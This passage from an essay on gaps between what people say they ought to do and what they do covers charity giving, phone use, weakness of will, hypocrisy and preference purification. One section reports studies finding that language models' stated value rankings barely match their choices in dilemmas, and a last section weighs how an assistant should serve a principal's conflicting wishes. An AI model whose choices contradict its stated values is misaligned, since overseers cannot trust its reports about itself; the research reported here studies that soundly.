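List and Gallet found that the bias also depended on whether people were valuing something they could take home or a public good, and on whether they were asked about paying for it or being paid to give it up. A single ratio for people in general therefore depends on which studies were available.

These ratios compare what people predict they would pay with what they actually pay, not with what they prescribe. But they indicate how much of Mara's gap could arise because her answer doesn't commit her to giving anything. Someone who gives 5 would say she would give about 7 if the median ratio applied to her, and 15 if the factor of 3 did. Mara says 20, and she is talking about what people ought to do, so we can't find out what she means simply by dividing her answer by 3.

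### Phones and social media

Phones record what people do minute by minute, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked about 2,000 American smartphone users and let a randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits on their own apps. People who could set limits used social media about 16% less than those who couldn't.

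Here the limits represent what people want of themselves, and recorded screen time represents what they choose. The researchers fitted a model of habit and temptation to the data and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Much like Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this estimate compares people's actual phone use with what the model implies it would be without temptation. It is larger than the drop in use that the limits produced, partly because people in the model underestimate how tempted they will be and because today's use strengthens tomorrow's habit.

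A time limit on one's own phone is no more a prescription than a lock on one's own biscuits.

Most social media companies rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies and similar reactions, which treats a click as a revealed preference. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter in a study published in 2025. They showed users posts picked by the engagement algorithm and posts from a chronological feed, and asked about each one. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked. Those posts were more hostile to the other side, and users said the posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

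When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and partisan hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with what users already believed, which many of them might not prescribe either. The distance in this study is the difference in average ratings between two feeds. That difference shows that the algorithm's feed departs from what people say they want, but part of it may come from the algorithm's predictions rather than people's choices. Replying to an infuriating post also doesn't mean that a user chose it over a better one, because she may never have seen the better one.

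### The same comparison in language models

Since 2025, several groups have compared language models' stated values with the models' choices. Models can answer thousands of questions, so they are useful for testing methods of measurement. The results are not evidence about people, because a model's stated values and its choices in a story both come from training on human text and from its developers' later adjustments, and neither has consequences for the model.

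In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. For the stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between every pair of values, using five wordings of the question. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each, such as whether to report another AI system for faking results if the report would halt promising treatments. Another model identified the values behind each action. A value gained points when the model being tested chose an action that value supported and lost points when it chose the alternative, as in chess ratings.

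A rank correlation measured the distance between the ranking each model gave when asked and the ranking its choices implied, with 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models placed privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. Overall, each model's two rankings look roughly unrelated. The negative signs don't show that the models valued the opposite of what they said, because two unrelated rankings of 16 items would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time.

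Revealed rankings were also more consistent than stated ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. But the researchers measured the consistency of choices across five settings, such as healthcare and education, and the consistency of statements across the five wordings of the question. The models were asked for a prescription in one wording ("Which should take precedence?"), a description of their behaviour in another ("In practice, do you act in favor of" one value or the other) and a preference in a third ("Which is a more important value to you?"). A thoughtful person might answer these three questions differently. The "choices" were also answers to questions about imaginary situations, so the study compared two kinds of statement.

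*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the procedure with 24 models and changed only the permitted answers. A model could now answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking a value or an action. The researchers excluded these neutral answers when computing the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
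| On neither side | Varied widely between models |
| When stating values only | Much higher, rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B |
| On both sides | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model must choose between two values it has no settled view about, its answer adds noise to its stated ranking. Letting it decline removes those answers, and the stated ranking then agrees better with its choices in dilemmas. But when models could decline in the dilemmas too, some did so almost every time, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. The models' values presumably stayed the same throughout, yet an observer could have reported a small gap or a complete mismatch, depending on where the models were allowed to decline.

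The observer should still let Mara answer "I can't say", but has to report how often she declined on each side, and shouldn't compare her gap with that of someone who had to answer everything. Mahajan and colleagues also tried showing each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely made the model's choices match its ranking, and often made them match less well.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions in ten wordings each, followed by specific cases. They measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the cases. By the difference in probability, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged nearly the same, at 0.371 and 0.355. But by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which gives more weight to behaviour that the stated preference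 made very unlikely, GPT-4.1 was much further from its principles, at 0.697 against 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, if a model endorses a principle half the time and follows it 90% of the time, the difference in probability is 0.40 and the divergence is 0.37. If it endorses the principle 99% of the time and follows it 59% of the time, the difference is still 0.40, but the divergence is 1.22.

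Some of the gaps between models' general answers and their specific choices may not be inconsistencies. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the specific case, the model had to answer as Peter and say which of two women he liked. Someone could like either woman whatever they believed about people in general. In another case, a model that had approved of sacrificing one life to save five had to decide whether to sacrifice two, and refusing would not contradict its earlier answer.

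Chiu and colleagues at least recovered two rankings for the same AI model, one from its choices and one from what it prescribed. The studies of people provide less information. Batson's participants each made one assignment and named one fair procedure. Schwitzgebel and Rust's professors gave one percentage for what ought to be done and another for what they had done. Those answers are enough to calculate a weight only if we already accept a formula like Mara's. Allcott and colleagues fitted a utility model, but their main estimate describes their sample as a whole, and it compares people's choices with what they want for themselves rather than with what they prescribe.

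None of these studies fitted one utility function to a person's choices and another to the same person's prescriptions. Andreoni and Miller fitted functions to what people gave away, without asking them what people ought to give. Keswani and colleagues modelled people's views about who should get a kidney, but none of them was allocating a real kidney.

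## What does a gap show about the person?

Mara gives 5 and says that anyone in her position ought to give 20. She may be weak-willed, or she may not mean what she says. She may doubt that the charity does any good, or be paying off a loan the observer doesn't know about. She may see 20 as an ideal that she admires but doesn't demand of anyone. Or she may simply forget, and the observer has mistaken her forgetting for a preference. All six explanations fit the same bank statement, so the observer needs to change something and see how she responds.

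| Explanation | What the observer does | What Mara does if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Offers a standing order for 20 that she can't cancel, starting in three months | Signs it |
| False belief | Shows her good evidence that the charity works | Gives more |
| Missed constraint | Waits for the loan to end | Gives more from that month on |
| Wrong choice model (forgetting) | Sends a reminder every month | Gives more when it arrives |
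| Ideal, not a demand | Asks about a neighbour in her position who gives 5 | Finds no fault with him |
| Insincerity | Asks again, anonymously | Names a lower figure |

Weakness of will and forgetting are easy to confuse because a standing order would fix both. But someone who merely forgets will be content with an order she can cancel at any time, while someone who expects temptation has a reason to want one she can't cancel.

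The delay matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes George Ainslie's argument that people discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*, which makes them switch to a smaller reward when it is close at hand. In a simple version, a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in months. Suppose spending the disputed 15 is worth 15 to Mara on payday, and giving it away is worth 20 to her a month later, when the charity writes to say what it did. On payday she compares 15 with 20/2 = 10 and spends the money. Three months earlier she compares 15/4 = 3.75 with 20/5 = 4, so she would sign.

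She might refuse to sign the order only because she wants to keep money free for emergencies, so the observer can have the order lapse if she loses her job. Signing doesn't prove that she has unusually poor self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that planning ahead and relying on outside support may work better than resisting temptation when it comes, and that people with a reputation for self-control may seldom have to resist.

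The other tests can mislead as well. Mara might give more after seeing the evidence only because someone has taken an interest in her giving, so the observer should compare those months with months when she received something irrelevant. The anonymous question still won't reveal self-deception.

The gap may also have more than one cause. Suppose she forgets in seven months out of twelve and gives 12 in the others, for an average of 5. Suppose also that good evidence about the charity would raise her gift from 12 to 18 in the months she remembers. Reminders alone would raise her average by 7, and evidence alone would raise it by 2.5. Together they would raise it by 13, because the evidence would then increase her gift every month. How much of the gap of 15 is due to her doubts therefore depends on the order of correction. It is 2.5 if the observer corrects her doubts first and 6 if the reminders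 come first.

### Can she mean it and still not do it?

Suppose the observer has ruled out the loan, the doubts and the forgetting, and Mara still gives 5. On Hare's strict view, she either can't give 20 or doesn't fully mean her "ought".

"Can't" covers psychological inability. Hare's example was Medea, who on his account was helpless against her emotions. Reading "can't" this way protects the theory from many counterexamples, but there must be some independent sign of helplessness, or every failure to act will count as helplessness. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly. He described taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles, but without snatching or wolfing them down. If Mara gives 20 in the month her sister is watching, she could probably have given it in the other months too.

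Hare had a good reason to kehis view. He argued that if judging an act best had no special connection with doing it, failing to do it would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. But it is odder, since Mara's gap of 5 calls for an explanation.

Donald Davidson tried to keep the connection and allow for weakness of will. On his account, a weak-willed person judges that the reasons she has considered favour one act, but doesn't conclude outright that it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but isn't ready to call him the murderer. Mara might likewise say that everything she can think of favours giving 20, without concluding that giving 20 is better. Michael Bratman replied with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start.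 Sam says outright that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking. Cases like this are familiar, yet Davidson has to deny that they happen as described.

Many philosophers now defend a weaker connection than Hare's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), *internalists* think a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, though other desires can outweigh it and depression or weakness of will can defeat it. *Externalists* think judgement and motivation usually go together only because most people also have a suitable desire, such as wanting to do what is right. As Bromwich (2013) notes, externalists often cite psychopaths and people with depression, who seem to make sincere moral judgements without being moved at all. Internalists reply that such people are ill, don't fully grasp the moral words, or are only reporting what others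 call wrong.

The internalist Michael Smith appeals to what happens when people change their moral judgements. If someone who has protested outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. An observer could test Mara in the same way. Suppose she comes to think that the money ought to go to flood relief instead of her usual charity. If she then redirects her 5, her moral judgement probably motivates her to some degree, though not enough to get her to give 20. Externalists would predict the same of anyone who wants to do right, so the test can't settle their dispute with Smith. The two sides disagree about people with no moral motivation at all, and Mara, who gives something every year, is probably not one of them.

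On views weaker than Hare's, a lasting gap is evidence of insincerity but not proof. Suppose the observer is 80% sure that the person is sincere, and that in any year 40% of sincere people and 10% of insincere people would close the gap. The observer should be 73% sure after one year without change and, if the rates stay the same, 54% sure after three, which still leaves the question open.

Richard Holton thinks this debate has misidentified weakness of will, which he defines as unreasonably abandoning a *resolution*, an intention formed to withstand expected temptations. Mara has never resolved to give 20, so by this definition her gap isn't weakness of will, however much she disapproves of it. After later experiments, Holton and May suggested in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the ordinary idea has no strict definition and that several factors affect when people apply it.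 An observer should therefore say whether Mara broke a resolution or acted against her judgement, and let the reader decide whether to call it weakness of will.

Some people who break a resolution still think they ought to have kept it, while others decide afterwards that it didn't matter. Alison McIntyre thinks the first group is usually more rational, because they are at least clear about their reasons. If Mara had resolved to give 20, failed, and then said that 10 was plenty, she would have a smaller gap but, by this argument, a worse failing.

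The fault may also lie in the judgement. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry, though she is miserable and has no great talent for it. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Mara's reluctance could also be well founded if it reflects something her principle leaves out, such as how little she has saved. Critics answer that Emily still reasoned badly, since she believed she was making a mistake. Both points seem right, but only Arpaly's bears on how much Mara ought to give.

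### When a gap becomes hypocrisy

A person can fall short of her own standard without being a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein (2017) argue in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that hypocrites are people who undermine their claim to moral authority because their actions don't match their judgements. Moral authority here means the standing to guide others, settle doubtful cases, and give or withhold esteem. Priests and politicians have a lot of it, but anyone can claim a little by moralising.

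Mara claims almost no moral authority when she answers a researcher's question in private. If she tells off her neighbour for giving 5, she is a hypocrite because she claims that authority, even if he never took her seriously. She could avoid the charge by starting with "I'm in no position to criticise, but". Even if she is a hypocrite, her criticism might be correct. Isserow and Klein give the example of a friend with a wardrobe full of furs who objects to someone's new mink coat. The friend's furs are a reason to doubt her commitment, but they don't show that buying the coat was fine.

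This account explains why the same gap of 15 can be harmless in one person and disgraceful in another. An observer therefore can't detect hypocrisy from the two utility functions alone, since neither records whom Mara has lectured.

People may also condemn hypocrites so harshly because moral talk works as a signal. Someone who condemns stinginess leads others to expect generosity from her, and she gains their trust whether or not she deserves it. Suppose that trust is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, and that others discover a false claim one time in five. A miser then gains on average by condemning stinginess unless the penalty for being discovered is greater than 5. Sincere people run little risk of that penalty, so a harsh enough one makes moral talk more informative. Jillian Jordan and colleagues reported evidence for this idea in 2017. People in their studies judged hypocrites harshly,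 but were much more lenient toward those who sent no false signal because they admitted that they sometimes broke the rule they were defending.

The psychologist Kurzban, in *Hypocrisy*, expects everyone to be inconsistent because different specialised systems in the brain produce our words and our actions. He still thinks we should hold hypocrites accountable. His argument would lead us to expect some gap in Mara's case, but it doesn't explain why she falls short on giving and not on paying the rent.

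### Is there a rational Mara underneath?

Economists also disagree about what is good for people whose choices conflict. In 2008, John Beshears and colleagues distinguished the preferences that choices reveal from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when, for example, a decision is complicated or one option takes effect if people do nothing. Economists then have to work out what someone would choose if they made no mistakes.

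In Mara's case, much depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose she still forgets in seven months out of twelve, and also thinks the charity has only a 21% chance of doing any good, when it is almost certain to.

| What the observer corrects | Weight on giving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| Her forgetting | 0.12 |
| Her doubts | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.39 |

Correcting her doubts alone would close the gap. Correcting her forgetting as well makes her nearly twice as generous as she says anyone ought to be. She may be that generous, but the result depends on the formula assumed for her utility function, so it is weak grounds for sending the charity 39.

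In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the whole procedure, which they call *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have no good reason to assume an error-free Mara exists beneath the one who forgets and doubts. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a form of purification in a comment, and they acknowledged in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

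A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, holds that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on *structural* rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of *procedural* rationality (how she reasons). The observer then asks which preferences would make Mara's attitudes coherent. This is more plausible psychologically, but it doesn't determine how her gap should be closed, because she could become coherent by giving 20 or by deciding that 5 is enough.

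Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid the problem by using choices alone. In their approach, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a donation form offers 5, 20 and 50. Mara keeps 5 when the form arrives with 5 ticked, keeps 20 when it arrives with 20 ticked, and never picks 50. The observer can conclude that 5 and 20 are both better for her than 50, but can't rank 5 against 20 without a reason to discard one of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel would let the observer discard a choice she made under a misunderstanding, for instance if she thought the ticked amount was compulsory.

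Sugden concludes instead that policy should give people more opportunities to choose and stop trying to satisfy the preferences they would have had without their mistakes. For Mara, this would mean offering her a standing order, telling her what is known about the charity, and accepting whatever she does.

### Which side should an assistant serve?

Someone who has to act without Mara can't offer her a choice. Suppose she leaves her monthly 100 with an assistant, human or machine, and can't be reached for a year.

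The case for sending 5 is that she has chosen it month after month with her own money. Her choices may also reflect things she never mentions, like Emily's unhappiness. An assistant who sends 20 spends 15 more a month in a way she has praised but never authorised.

Baron offers an argument for siding with her judgements. He defines goals as the standards people use to evaluate outcomes, and thinks we can measure them better by asking people to judge outcomes than by watching what they choose. A choice that conflicts with a person's goals is then, on the face of it, a mistake. But this argument isn't enough for the assistant to settle on 20. Mara's "ought" is a rule for everyone in her position, and Baron distinguishes the norms people endorse from their goals. The assistant would first need to know whether she thinks her own year goes better if the charity gets 20.

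The assistant could instead treat her choices and her prescription as two pieces of evidence about what she would want done. Sending 5 wastes 13% of her budget by her prescribed function, and sending 20 wastes 9% by her revealed function. Sending 12 wastes less than 3% by either, so it is a sensible hedge if the assistant can't tell which function to trust, though Mara might come home and say she never wanted to send 12. The assistant can do better if it knows why she falls short. If she only forgets, it should send what she sends when she remembers, but if she has a loan to pay off, it should leave her money alone.

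In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that designers of AI systems put too much weight on questions like this one. They criticise the "preferentist" approach, which models people as roughly maximising a utility function, treats such maximisation as the standard of rationality, and builds AI systems to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, and may hold values that they can't trade off against one another. Expected utility theory also places no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so a miser with consistent preferences meets its standard.

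Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so a general-purpose assistant can't learn from Mara's preferences which of them to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such an assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and that AI systems in general should follow norms suited to their roles. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those norms, they argue. They also criticise current training methods for treating people's judgements about a particular norm as their preferences all things considered. An observer makes the same mistake by treating Mara's "ought" as what she wants overall.

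The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues supports part of this criticism, but it doesn't test the alternative, because the researchers replaced one kind of preference with another and never tried a norm for how a news feed should behave.

The proposal has its own difficulties. A good assistant presumably does what its employer wants, within limits, so applying the norm still requires knowing what Mara wants. The negotiation could also go badly for her, because her charity has a stake in how assistants handle donations and might argue for a norm of 50. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Dividing 100 a month between two uses looks like such a task.

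Still, the norms of an assistant's role settle some questions that her two utility functions leave open. A competent human assistant doesn't give away his employer's money just because she once said that people ought to be generous. Before she leaves, he reminds her that she gives 5 but has said people should give 20, and asks which amount he should send and what would change her mind while she is away.
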